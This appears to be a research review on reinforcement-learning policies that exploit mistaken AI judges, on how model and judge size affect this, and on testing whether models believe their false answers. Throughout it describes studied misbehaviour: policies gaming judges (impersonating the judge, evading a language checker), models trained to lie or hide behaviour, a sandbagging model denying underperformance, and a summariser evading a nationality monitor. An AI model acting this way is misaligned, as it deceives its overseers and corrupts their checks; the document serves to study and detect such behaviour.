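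Six runs are weak evidence for this, and the result depends on how the ratio is measured. When it is measured over the first 30 steps, the layout feature on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than the word feature on HealthBench at all three bonus sizes tested, but the policy exploited the layout feature much later each time. The ratio also omits how common the feature is, which is one of the two factors that determine exposure.

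Exploitation began earlier when the bonus was larger. For particular words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Once exploitation had begun, the layout feature spread more slowly than the others, perhaps because it was harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout in only 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%.

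Some of the policies also became worse at the task. The one trained to praise its own health answers scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the original model.

### What carries over to false beliefs

Most of these errors concern the form of an answer. An empty claim of authority can win approval on any maths problem, so the policy has a chance to discover it on every problem. A judge that believes bananas are green rewards that claim only on questions about bananas, and a well-informed policy rarely makes it. Rewards for a planted falsehood should therefore be very rare early in training. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which trained a policy against a judge with false beliefs about well-known facts.

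Suppose a quarter of the 256 answers in each step concern facts the judge has wrong, the policy gives the planted falsehood once in 1,000 of those answers, and the judge accepts it 93% of the time. The exposure is then 64 × 0.001 × 0.93, or about 0.06 rewarded falsehoods per step. Over 300 steps, the policy would collect about 18, spread over all the target facts. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation began only after at least 234 rewarded answers of one kind.

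Fewer might be enough here, because the mistaken judge also rejects the true answer. On a question about bananas, as on a very hard maths problem, almost nothing the policy normally says earns a reward. If one answer in eight is "green" and the judge accepts only that one, that answer's advantage is about 2.5, higher than the average for accepted answers on the hard maths problems. The policy might also find a wording of the true answer that the judge accepts, as Qwen got past the English-language checker by switching to Chinese.

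A judge trained on reversed labels is easier to exploit, because it accepts any wrong answer on the topic. If half of the 256 answers concern fruit, the policy misreads 10% of those passages, and the judge accepts 90% of those mistakes, the exposure is about 11.5 accepted wrong answers. This may partly explain why small models learned to answer falsely in the fruit experiment.

Falsehoods might also spread from one fact to another. Deng and colleagues' training simulator allows cheating on one programming problem to affect the chance of cheating on others. Similarly, a policy that has learned to give false answers about obscure fruits might start to call bananas green, even if it had never tried that answer before.

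There is some evidence on errors of substance. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge accepted wrong solutions to maths problems, but the solutions had also become longer, so the policy may still have been exploiting the judge's errors about form. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used wrong answer keys, which reward a particular false answer and reject the true one. Language models had generated some of these wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the model-generated keys lowered average accuracy on five maths tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The tests used different problems from those in training, so the scores don't show whether the policies had learned the wrong answers they were rewarded for.

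A direct test would start with a few dozen facts that the policy knows and a judge that reliably accepts a false version of each. Before training, the experimenters would sample the policy thousands of times per fact to measure how often it gives the planted falsehood. They would then add some of the falsehoods to a short round of supervised fine-tuning in different amounts, rotating the amounts across several copies of the policy and leaving one copy without any. They would calculate each falsehood's exposure by multiplying its measured rate by the judge's acceptance rate and by the number of answers per step about that fact, and record the predicted order before starting GRPO.

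If exposure governs false beliefs too, the copy without added falsehoods should stay truthful longest, and the others should adopt the falsehoods roughly in the predicted order. If the policy starts giving false answers about facts with almost no exposure soon after the others, it has probably generalized from them. The experimenters should also train the same copies against a judge without the false beliefs, because the added examples might teach the falsehoods on their own.

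## How the size of the model and of the judge matters

Lyu and colleagues studied a policy with only 1.5 billion weights, and many of the other policies in this research are also small. The results may not apply to the much larger models in everyday use, because a larger policy might exploit a judge's errors more, or more selectively, and a larger judge might prevent this.

### Larger policies in the fruit experiment

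The earliest evidence comes from Hofstätter and colleagues, who trained policies of different sizes in 2023. The larger policies told more targeted falsehoods and needed fewer fruit questions to learn them. Raising the share of fruit questions from 25% to 75% had little effect on Llama2-7B or GPT-3.5-Turbo but a greater effect on the smaller models. The two truthful examples in the prompt also had less effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo than on Llama2-7B.

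Larger policies' better reading could explain part of this trend, because the score for targeted falsehoods subtracts the rate of false answers on other topics. Suppose a small and a large policy both answer 80% of fruit questions falsely, but the small one misreads 35% of the ordinary passages and the large one only 15%. The small policy scores 45 points and the large one 65, even though they exploit the judge's error equally often. Reporting the two rates separately for each model size would show whether larger policies answer more fruit questions falsely or just make fewer mistakes elsewhere.

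The models differed in more than size. GPT-3.5-Turbo came from another developer, was already trained for conversation, and seems to have had only supervised fine-tuning. The GPT-Neo models are a fairer comparison because they belong to one family, but the largest that the team names has only 2.7 billion weights.

### "Are you sure?"

The team also tested whether policies would stand by their answers. They took questions and answers from the test set, added "Are you sure?", and forced the policies to reply yes or no.

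GPT-3.5-Turbo trained without fruit questions confirmed true answers and withdrew false ones. After training on fruit questions alone, it withdrew true answers and confirmed false ones on every topic. After training on a mixture of questions, this reversal was more specific to fruit. In one exchange, the passage stated that apples are round, but the model answered that they are square and insisted on it when asked. When the team showed it a correct answer from GPT-4 instead, it apologised for the confusion and withdrew the answer.

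The smaller models answered the follow-up question more or less at random. Hofstätter and colleagues think this is because the question was unlike anything in the models' training, so the result doesn't show that small models are more likely to admit a falsehood.

GPT-3.5-Turbo may have defended its answers because it had learned to contradict the passage and applied that habit to a new kind of question. If the passage describes round apples, a model with this habit would say "yes" when asked whether "square" is correct and "no" when asked whether "round" is. Its replies look like a cover-up because nobody had trained it to defend its answers, but the habit alone would produce the same replies.

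### A model that judges its own answers

The fruit results suggest that larger policies are more dangerous, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* gives a reason to expect the opposite on tasks where the judge accepts right answers. Besides the Gemma runs described earlier, it trained Qwen3 models of four sizes by self-play, in which one model is both the policy and the judge.

In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, then judged them without an answer key. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected, and makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The prompt asked for only a final answer and brief working, and the model's usual reasoning was switched off, which kept accuracy low.

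On the full test of 1,319 problems, Qwen3-4B at first accepted 71.6% of its answers, and 20.9% were correct. After self-play it accepted 93.8%, and 20.2% were correct. The judge–truth gap had grown from 51 points to about 74. Two controls help to explain this:

- When the reward depended on the right answer instead of the judge's verdict, the gap hardly moved and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts.
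- The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, whereas the Gemma policy's answers had grown longer. Length can't be what won approval here.

### Why the gap cannot exceed the error rate

Let A be the policy's accuracy, and FPR and FNR the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The judge's overall acceptance rate is

A(1 − FNR) + (1 − A)FPR.

Subtracting A gives the judge–truth gap:

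gap = (1 − A)FPR − A × FNR.

The gap equals (1 − A) × FPR − A × FNR, where A is the policy's accuracy. Because FPR is at most 1 and FNR is at least 0, the gap can't exceed the policy's error rate, 1 − A. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B had A = 0.209, FPR = 0.651 and FNR = 0.036, which gives a gap of about 0.51 and a ceiling of 0.79. Training then raised FPR to about 0.91, which brought the gap close to that ceiling.

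This bound follows from the definitions, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, although the paper describes it as falsifiable. An experiment can test whether accuracy stays the same during training. If it does, the policy's accuracy before training limits how large the gap can become.

When the models could reason before answering, they solved 76% to 88% of the problems, and the gap after training was only 9 to 12 points. In one such run, on a reworked version of the problems, Qwen3-4B still accepted 54% of its wrong answers, but it had far fewer of them.

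### Four sizes of policy

The study repeated the version without reasoning on 128 test problems with models of four sizes, averaging three runs for each.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Judge accepts after | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18% | 16% | 79% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 30% | 91% | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 33% | 95% | 62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 39% | 92% | 53 |

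Only the 14B model has a clearly smaller gap, and it differs from the 8B model's gap by about 11 of the 128 problems. After training, the judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers from the 4B model, 93% from the 8B and 89% from the 14B, so the larger models' mistakes were no easier to spot. Each model judged itself, so the policy and the judge were always the same size, and the sweep can't separate their effects.

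Accuracy on the task matters more than size. A 4B model that is allowed to reason has less opportunity to exploit its judge than a 14B model that is not allowed to.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge fixed and varied only the size of the policy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as points the answer should mention. Every 25 steps, three stronger models regraded the answers. The researchers counted a criterion that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited as wrongly credited if all three stronger models rejected it.

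The larger policies wrote better answers by the stronger models' standard, but at all three sizes about 39% of new credits were undeserved at the first check, and that share rose by about 25 points over training. The researchers trained each size only once, so they could have missed a modest difference between sizes.

Other comparisons found mixed effects of model size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models exploited the reward less, but the lowest rate, for a 32B model with the better of two rewards and clean data, was still 11.9%. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible exploitation only above a certain model size, and the score for it rose from 0.48 at 7B to 0.65 at 14B. This exploitation appeared together with the ability to model the evaluator, as measured by direct questions.

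Size may also affect how crude the exploit is. The smallest model in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), with 0.6 billion weights, began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", whether or not the response was truthful.

### When the judge rejects the true answer

These results are compatible if accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones affect training differently. In the self-play study, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers. Training therefore gave a policy no incentive to answer wrongly when it could solve the problem, so a more capable policy produced fewer wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly accept.

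A mistaken judge removes that protection on the facts it has wrong. Take the invented judge from the audit, which accepts 8% of true answers about its target facts and 93% of the planted falsehoods. A policy that is right about 95% of these facts, and gives the planted falsehood for the rest, has a gap of

0.05 × 0.93 − 0.95 × 0.92,

or −83 points, because the judge rejects nearly everything it says. If the policy switches to the planted falsehoods, its accuracy falls to zero and the gap becomes +93 points. The bound still holds, but the ceiling has moved from 5 points to 100. The policy's accuracy beforehand offers no protection if training rewards it for giving that accuracy up.

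Greater ability might even help such a policy recognise which questions the judge gets wrong. In the fruit experiment, the larger policies came closer to giving false answers only to those questions.

In reinforcement learning, though, a well-informed policy may take longer to discover a falsehood that the judge rewards. Suppose a small policy initially gives the wrong baking temperature once in 100 answers and a large one once in 10,000. Suppose also that 64 answers per step concern the target facts and the judge accepts 93% of the falsehoods. If these error rates held for 300 steps, the small policy would be rewarded for about 180 falsehoods and the large one for about two. Similarly, in *Countdown-Code*, the 3B model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while the 7B model needed examples first.

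A larger policy might therefore start lying later but lie more precisely. Supervised fine-tuning would remove the delay, so if GPT-3.5-Turbo had only supervised training, the fruit experiment could not show a delay in that model.

### Whether a larger judge prevents exploitation

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) varied the sizes of the policy and the judge separately. It used GRPO to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on school maths, against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The judges had no answer key and did not change during training.

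Wang measured how far each judge's performance had worsened by the "fooled fraction",

(FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the fraction is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. For the 0.5B policy, the averages over steps 101 to 150 were:

| Judge family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.82 (3B) | 0.37 (7B) |
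| Llama 3 | 0.83 (3B) | 0.67 (8B) |
| OLMo-2 | 0.99 (1B) | 0.85 (7B) |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. But judges of nearly the same size from different families ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, so an experimenter can't choose a safe judge by size alone. The judge's initial ability to score right answers above wrong ones was a better guide, although it didn't rank every judge correctly.

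The exploits were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent answers. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted the answer. The 0.5B policy's accuracy on new problems stayed at about 33% under that judge but fell to 2% under the weakest one.

Wang also tested whether the judge's strength relative to the policy determines how quickly it is fooled. A 3B judge is about six times the size of the 0.5B policy, and a 7B judge is about five times the size of the 1.5B policy. If this ratio were what mattered, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. This suggests that the judge's own skill matters more, but 12 pairings of policy and judge are too few to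 rule out the alternative. The size of the policy had no consistent effect.

Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67%, soon passed it and peaked at about 73%. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant.

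The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge was the same model as before, so this is evidence about how much the judge reasons, not about its size.

### The same wrong answers fool other judges

A larger judge might still be useful for checking a policy after training if it could catch errors that a smaller judge missed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested this by giving Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after self-play to judges that were not used in its training.

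| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although the policy had been trained against only one judge. The larger Qwen judges were somewhat better at rejecting wrong answers, but the 14B model still accepted about three-quarters of them. The Llama judge accepted the fewest wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Having a judge commit to its own answer first reduced its acceptance of wrong answers far more than making it larger did.

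Size helped more on programming problems. The 1.7B Qwen model accepted 45% of its own wrong programs and the 8B model accepted 26%, but the larger Gemma-3-12B accepted 60%. The models wrote these programs before any training against a judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a stronger judge. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend.

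But a better judge could not correct a fault in the rubric. The three strongest models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but also longer and less accurate, and the rubrics gave little weight to accuracy.

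A larger judge makes fewer slips, such as arithmetic errors, but a planted false belief changes the standard it grades against. If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F, it has no reason to mark "350°F" correct, however capable it is. A larger judge may also apply the belief more consistently and to more related questions, which would make the error easier for a policy to learn. This is a prediction, since the judges in these comparisons had no planted beliefs.

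### Falsehoods that models learn from text

A model can also pick up falsehoods from its pretraining text, and in 2021 larger models seemed to pick up more. On the 817 questions of *TruthfulQA*, the test of common misconceptions, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person.

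When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers attribute this to larger models predicting human text more accurately, including the superstitions in it. The larger models did better on questions that had the same wording pattern but no misconception behind them.

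This trend is no longer a good guide to current models. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the small Qwen3-4B answered 89.3% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully before self-play, and the judge–truth gap afterwards was slightly negative. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the newer model has had much more training in answering questions and the test has been public for years. But the two scores show that size alone doesn't make a model repeat common falsehoods. Later training can make a model more truthful, and training against a mistaken judge could make it less truthful to the same degree.

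### Whether strong students copy weak supervisors

Supervised fine-tuning on a judge's verdicts resembles weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) found that larger student models agreed with their supervisor less than smaller ones did, especially on examples the supervisor had got wrong, even though the training rewarded agreement.

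This may not hold for planted errors, because a simple planted rule is probably easier to copy than a small model's natural mistakes. The first tests in the 2023 paper suggested that students improve on their supervisors more when the supervisors' errors are hard to imitate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a similar summary of later theory, in which a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

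Which errors the student filters out also depends on what it learned before fine-tuning. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training could predict the student's improvement, on the idea that a student gains most from a supervisor whose knowledge complements its own. It studied 12 pairs, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion weights and students of 7 to 9 billion. By this reasoning, a policy that has already learned the right baking temperature is better able to filter out the judge's error than one that shares it.

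*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies something closer to a systematic error. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data but not in general, such as a watery background in pictures of water birds. The paper finds that a strong student can fail to outperform its teacher when some groups of examples are badly under-represented. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about. This could backfire with a planted falsehood, because a policy that has learned the judge's rule thoroughly may be most confident about the facts the judge has wrong.

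### Sizes that nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo against a judge with deliberately planted false beliefs. The fruit experiment trained policies ranging from a model with 350 million weights to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but used reinforcement learning only on open models with at most about seven billion weights. None of the policies was a modern reasoning model. Every mistaken judge was a Llama2-7B model, so there is no evidence on whether a larger or smaller judge would have changed the results.

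That judge had also learned reversed labels. No one has tested any combination of model and judge sizes with judges trained on invented documents, such as the 70B model of Slocum and colleagues.

A useful experiment would take three sizes of policy from one model family and three sizes of judge from another, plant the same false facts in every judge, and train each of the nine combinations several times. The experimenters would need to adjust the judges' training until all three accepted the falsehoods about equally often. Otherwise a larger judge might appear safer only because it accepted fewer of them. They should also measure how often each policy states the falsehoods before training, and then run both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. If large policies resist the falsehoods only in reinforcement learning, they are probably not producing them often enough for the judge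 to reward. If they resist in both, their knowledge of the facts may be protecting them.

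## Testing whether the model believes its false answers

If a policy trained against a mistaken judge says that cherries belong to the palm family, it may still believe that they belong to the rose family, or training may have changed its belief too. The answer alone doesn't show which, so experimenters need other evidence of what the policy believes.

### Stated, accepted and revealed belief

Hofstätter and colleagues defined three kinds of belief for the fruit experiment, all in terms of behaviour.

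A model's *stated belief* about a claim is its answer to a direct question about it, such as "Are bananas yellow?"

A model has an *accepted belief* in a claim if it acts as though it observes the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. In the fruit experiment, the model "observes" whatever the passage contains. For example, a model accepts what it reads if, when asked the colour of John's car, it answers "blue" when the passage mentions a blue car and "red" when the passage mentions a red one. If it instead answers "red" to the first passage and "green" to the second, its answers still depend on the passage, but its stated beliefs conflict with what it observed.

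A *revealed belief* is one that experimenters infer from a model's choice. They describe a situation in which one option is better if a claim is true and another is better if it is false. For example, Jeff's doctor has told him to eat more potassium, and the model has to suggest a banana or an apple. Suggesting the banana reveals a belief that bananas contain more potassium than apples.

Under these definitions, a model lies if its stated belief is false and doesn't match its accepted or revealed belief.

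### Changing the passage

To test for accepted belief, the experimenters ask the model about a claim twice, once with a passage that supports it and once with a passage that contradicts it. There are four possible results.

| Answer when the passage supports the claim | Answer when the passage contradicts the claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | The claim is false | Honest |
| The claim is true | The claim is true | Undetermined |
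| The claim is false | The claim is false | Undetermined |
| The claim is false | The claim is true | Lying |

The middle rows are undetermined because accepted belief depends on a change in behaviour, and here the behaviour doesn't change.

Hofstätter and colleagues illustrate the last row with GPT-3.5-Turbo after training on data that included fruit questions. When a passage said that apples have low potassium and the model was asked whether they have high potassium, it said yes, they are known for it. When another passage said that apples have high potassium and the model was asked whether they have low potassium, it answered "No", but added that apples are not a good source of potassium. Both times, the model's description of apples as a source of potassium contradicted the passage.

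This example is weaker than it looks because the question changed along with the passage and the second answer contradicts itself. "No" is the correct reply to "Do apples have low potassium?" when the passage says they have a lot, but the rest of the answer says they have little. Scoring only the first word would put this pair in an undetermined row, because the model would appear to affirm high potassium both times. Apples are also a fairly poor source of potassium in reality, so the model could have written the second explanation from general knowledge. A better pair would keep the question the same and ask about something the model can't already know, such as the colour of John's car.

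### Green bananas and yellow paint

The same kind of policy said that bananas are green whether the passage called them yellow or green. That result doesn't settle whether the policy believes its answer, so the team turned to scenarios.

In one scenario, Jack wants to paint something with his young daughter, who likes fruit and whose favourite colour is yellow. Offered a banana or an apple, the policy suggested the apple, as if it believed its answer that bananas are green. In the other, an artist wants to add some yellow to a still life, and the policy suggested the banana. Hofstätter and colleagues take this second choice as a sign that the answer was a lie.

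Two choices are too few to show what the policy believes, since a policy choosing at random would split them this way half the time. Some apples are yellow, and the policy may have had reasons unrelated to colour. The experimenters could have given the model the same scenarios before its fruit training, and then changed "yellow" to "green" to see whether the trained policy switched to the banana. More scenarios would also help. With ten, a policy choosing at random would have about a 1% chance of making at least nine choices that fit a belief that bananas are yellow.

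In a separate test, the team used ten scenarios for each of 12 claims. The best instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 were consistent about 80% of the time, where chance was about 50%, and GPT-4 exceeded 90% with techniques such as worked examples and written reasoning. The team argues from this that a large model probably has the same belief in a scenario as when it answers a question. But none of those models had gone through the fruit training, and the banana policy is an example of inconsistency.

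Training may also have changed the policy's belief in only some contexts. Slocum and colleagues' model, for example, used a false law of gravity but could identify it as false. If the policy didn't choose the banana by luck, it still had some access to the fact that bananas are yellow, but it may not have used that fact when it answered "green".

### What the passage test misses

A policy that had only learned to contradict passages about fruit would always fall in the lying row. It has to read the passage correctly to contradict it, so the test does show that it extracted the right information. But it may not regard its answer as false. Smith and colleagues point out that training a model to give wrong answers after a trigger may change which answer it takes to be right in that situation. A fruit policy could similarly treat the opposite of the passage as the correct response to a fruit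 question.

The honest row has a related problem, because a model can repeat a passage without believing it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* examined this with a "Jacobian lens", which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it points towards, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. The original Qwen3-8B rarely behaved as if a false fact in its prompt were true, so the researchers had it process text written by a fine-tuned model that did. During this text, the words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained the false fact than when it contained no fact. The pattern was similar when the model was only reading the prompt. Changing a passage to something false may therefore test whether a model reads the passage rather than whether it believes it.

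Asking the policy to make a decision that depends on the passage would be more informative than asking it about the passage directly. Suppose the passage says that cherries are in the rose family, and Anna is allergic to everything in that family. The policy might say "palm family" when asked directly but still warn Anna not to eat the cherries. If it drops the warning when the passage puts cherries in another family, it is using the right answer to advise Anna while denying it when asked directly. A policy that habitually contradicts passages might get Anna's question wrong too.

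The undetermined rows also make it hard to say how often a policy lies. Suppose experimenters test 200 true claims, each with its original passage and an altered one. They get 24 honest results, 110 lying results, 16 in which the policy affirms the claim both times, and 50 in which it denies the claim both times. The policy answered 160 of the original questions falsely, counting the 110 lying results and the 50 undetermined denials. Even if every result in the lying row is a real lie, the lie rate could be anywhere from 55%, if none of the 50 undetermined denials were lies, to 80%, if all of them were.

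Hofstätter and colleagues report many examples of lying, in models as small as GPT-Neo-1.3B and apparently more often in larger ones. They don't say how many pairs they tried, so their evidence shows that the pattern occurs but not how often.

### Reflexes and chosen falsehoods

Smith and colleagues object that standard supervised fine-tuning shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes. Training that makes "green" a more likely answer to a question about a banana's color may produce only a reflex, not a belief that bananas are green.

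Behaviour that looks cunning can also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The training data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have learned only to write less kindly about those applicants.

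A policy that gives a false answer by reflex may still know the right one. Whether its answer counts as a lie depends on whether it must have that knowledge in the same context. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes it. They note that some earlier studies counted a statement as a lie if the model held the contrary belief in any context. A policy that says "green" by reflex but elsewhere chooses the banana to add a splash of yellow could be lying by the looser standard but not by the stricter one.

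Smith and colleagues also identify a difficulty with revealed beliefs. Inferring a belief from an action requires some idea of what the agent wants. We can reasonably assume that a hungry dog wants food, but it is much less clear what a language model wants. The painting scenario reveals a belief only if the policy is trying to help Jack. A policy that had learned to give wrong answers about fruit might choose the apple for that reason, while still believing that bananas are yellow. In a text-only test, the choice is also just text, so it isn't obvious why it should be better evidence of belief than the direct answer.

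A model's beliefs can also change with its prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. But when a prompt gave Gemini a fictional role, telling it to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. The researchers think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. A true answer in one context is therefore only indirect evidence of what a model believed in another.

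### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by looking for *knowing falsehoods*, which are assertions that the model believes to be false. Such a statement can even be true, if the model is mistaken. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a result from a tool the model has just used.
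- The model says it reliably once the experimenters remove the pressure to say otherwise, changing as little else as possible.
- The model has done well in training that it could not have done well in without learning it.

On the first ground, many of the fruit policies' answers would count as knowing falsehoods. If the passage puts cherries in the rose family and the policy says "palm", the passage is enough to establish that the policy believes cherries are in the rose family, and there is no need to change the passage and ask again. This ground can classify an answer even when the four-case table can't, but it assumes that the policy read the passage and took it as evidence. Training against a mistaken judge may have changed whether the policy does so.

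The grounds can also conflict. If the passage says that bananas are green, the first ground supports a belief that bananas are green, but the third supports a belief that they are yellow, because the model learned that from its original training text. The definition doesn't establish which belief the model acts on.

The second ground is the most useful for a fine-tuned policy, but the pressure is hard to remove because training has built it into the weights. Experimenters can only remove cues that might trigger it, such as the format of the questions the judge graded.

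### What lie detectors can add

A lie detector that worked on trained models could give evidence of belief without relying on the policy's answers. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether they had lied and did not examine the models' internal activity.

Researchers first asked models questions neutrally, then repeated the questions under pressure, such as a threat or an assigned role. They measured lie detection by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Gemma-3 models, training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in the training data, but only to 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts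 and no such training.

The labels were also uncertain, since about 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information. Many apparent lies told to please a user seem to have been random variation, because adding a hint sometimes changed the answer in either direction. A policy that answers differently before and after training could be showing the same variation.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, did test methods of reading models' internal activity. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then trained 13 models of their own, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. They kept only the responses in which the model's written reasoning gave a clear sign that it knew about the behaviour.

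The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies classified as lies and the share of honest answers classified as honest. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed honesty and deception | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

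A language model that read the trained models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because of how the researchers had selected the responses. They also tested some of the same hidden behaviours by putting them in the prompt instead of training them in. The first probe was still near chance, but the second scored 0.85, so fine-tuning itself probably made the second probe less accurate, which is a problem for anyone testing a fine-tuned policy.

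Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven models of the same kinds and one of their own. They trained larger probes on up to 152,980 transcripts and compared the readings for a "yes" and a "no" reply to a follow-up question about truthfulness. In one test, two models made the same denial, one lying and one honest, and the probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Across the eight models, five scores were between 0.904 and 0.997, two were 0.81 and 0.83, and the lowest was 0.63.

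The lowest score came from a model trained to underperform on maths questions in English and deny doing so. Cooney and colleagues had found it reasoning about its underperformance on 94% of new maths questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it underperforms when someone asks about its behaviour, and the probe's score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. They may be right, but experimenters who treat a low score as evidence that a belief is absent need other evidence to tell when the probe has failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a second tool for interpreting internal activity.

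Reading the models' internals also had little advantage over asking them directly. When Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. None of these studies tested a policy trained against a judge with planted false beliefs, so a detector's high score in them is only modest evidence that it would work on such a policy.

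### A test battery for a fine-tuned policy

Testing should start before the policy trains against the judge. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers checked this with five answers to each question and dropped questions that the model got wrong. If all five answers must agree, a model that gives the true answer only 80% of the time would pass 33% of the time. Requiring ten matching answers, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did in one test, cuts this to 11%. The experimenters should also run the rest of the battery at this stage, because even the original model may choose the wrong option in some scenarios.

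After training, researchers should ask the model about the same facts outside the format that the judge graded. They could test a false belief about baking by asking for a cake recipe in ordinary conversation. They could also ask the question in another language, or show the model its own answer, attributed to another model, and ask whether it is correct. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what they actually believed. This only slightly reduced false beliefs that models had learned from invented documents, but greatly reduced those that came from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues warn that writing the start of the model's answer can change its belief if that opening contains part of the answer.

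A true answer in these tests suggests that the policy has kept its knowledge. A false answer is harder to interpret, because the policy may have come to believe it or may have learned to lie in more situations than the judge covered.

If the judged questions come with passages, the experimenters should next vary the passages while keeping each question's wording fixed. Some passages should contain invented details that the policy can't have learned in training, and some should be irrelevant to the question. The experimenters should report how many results fall in each row of the four-case table, including the undetermined ones.

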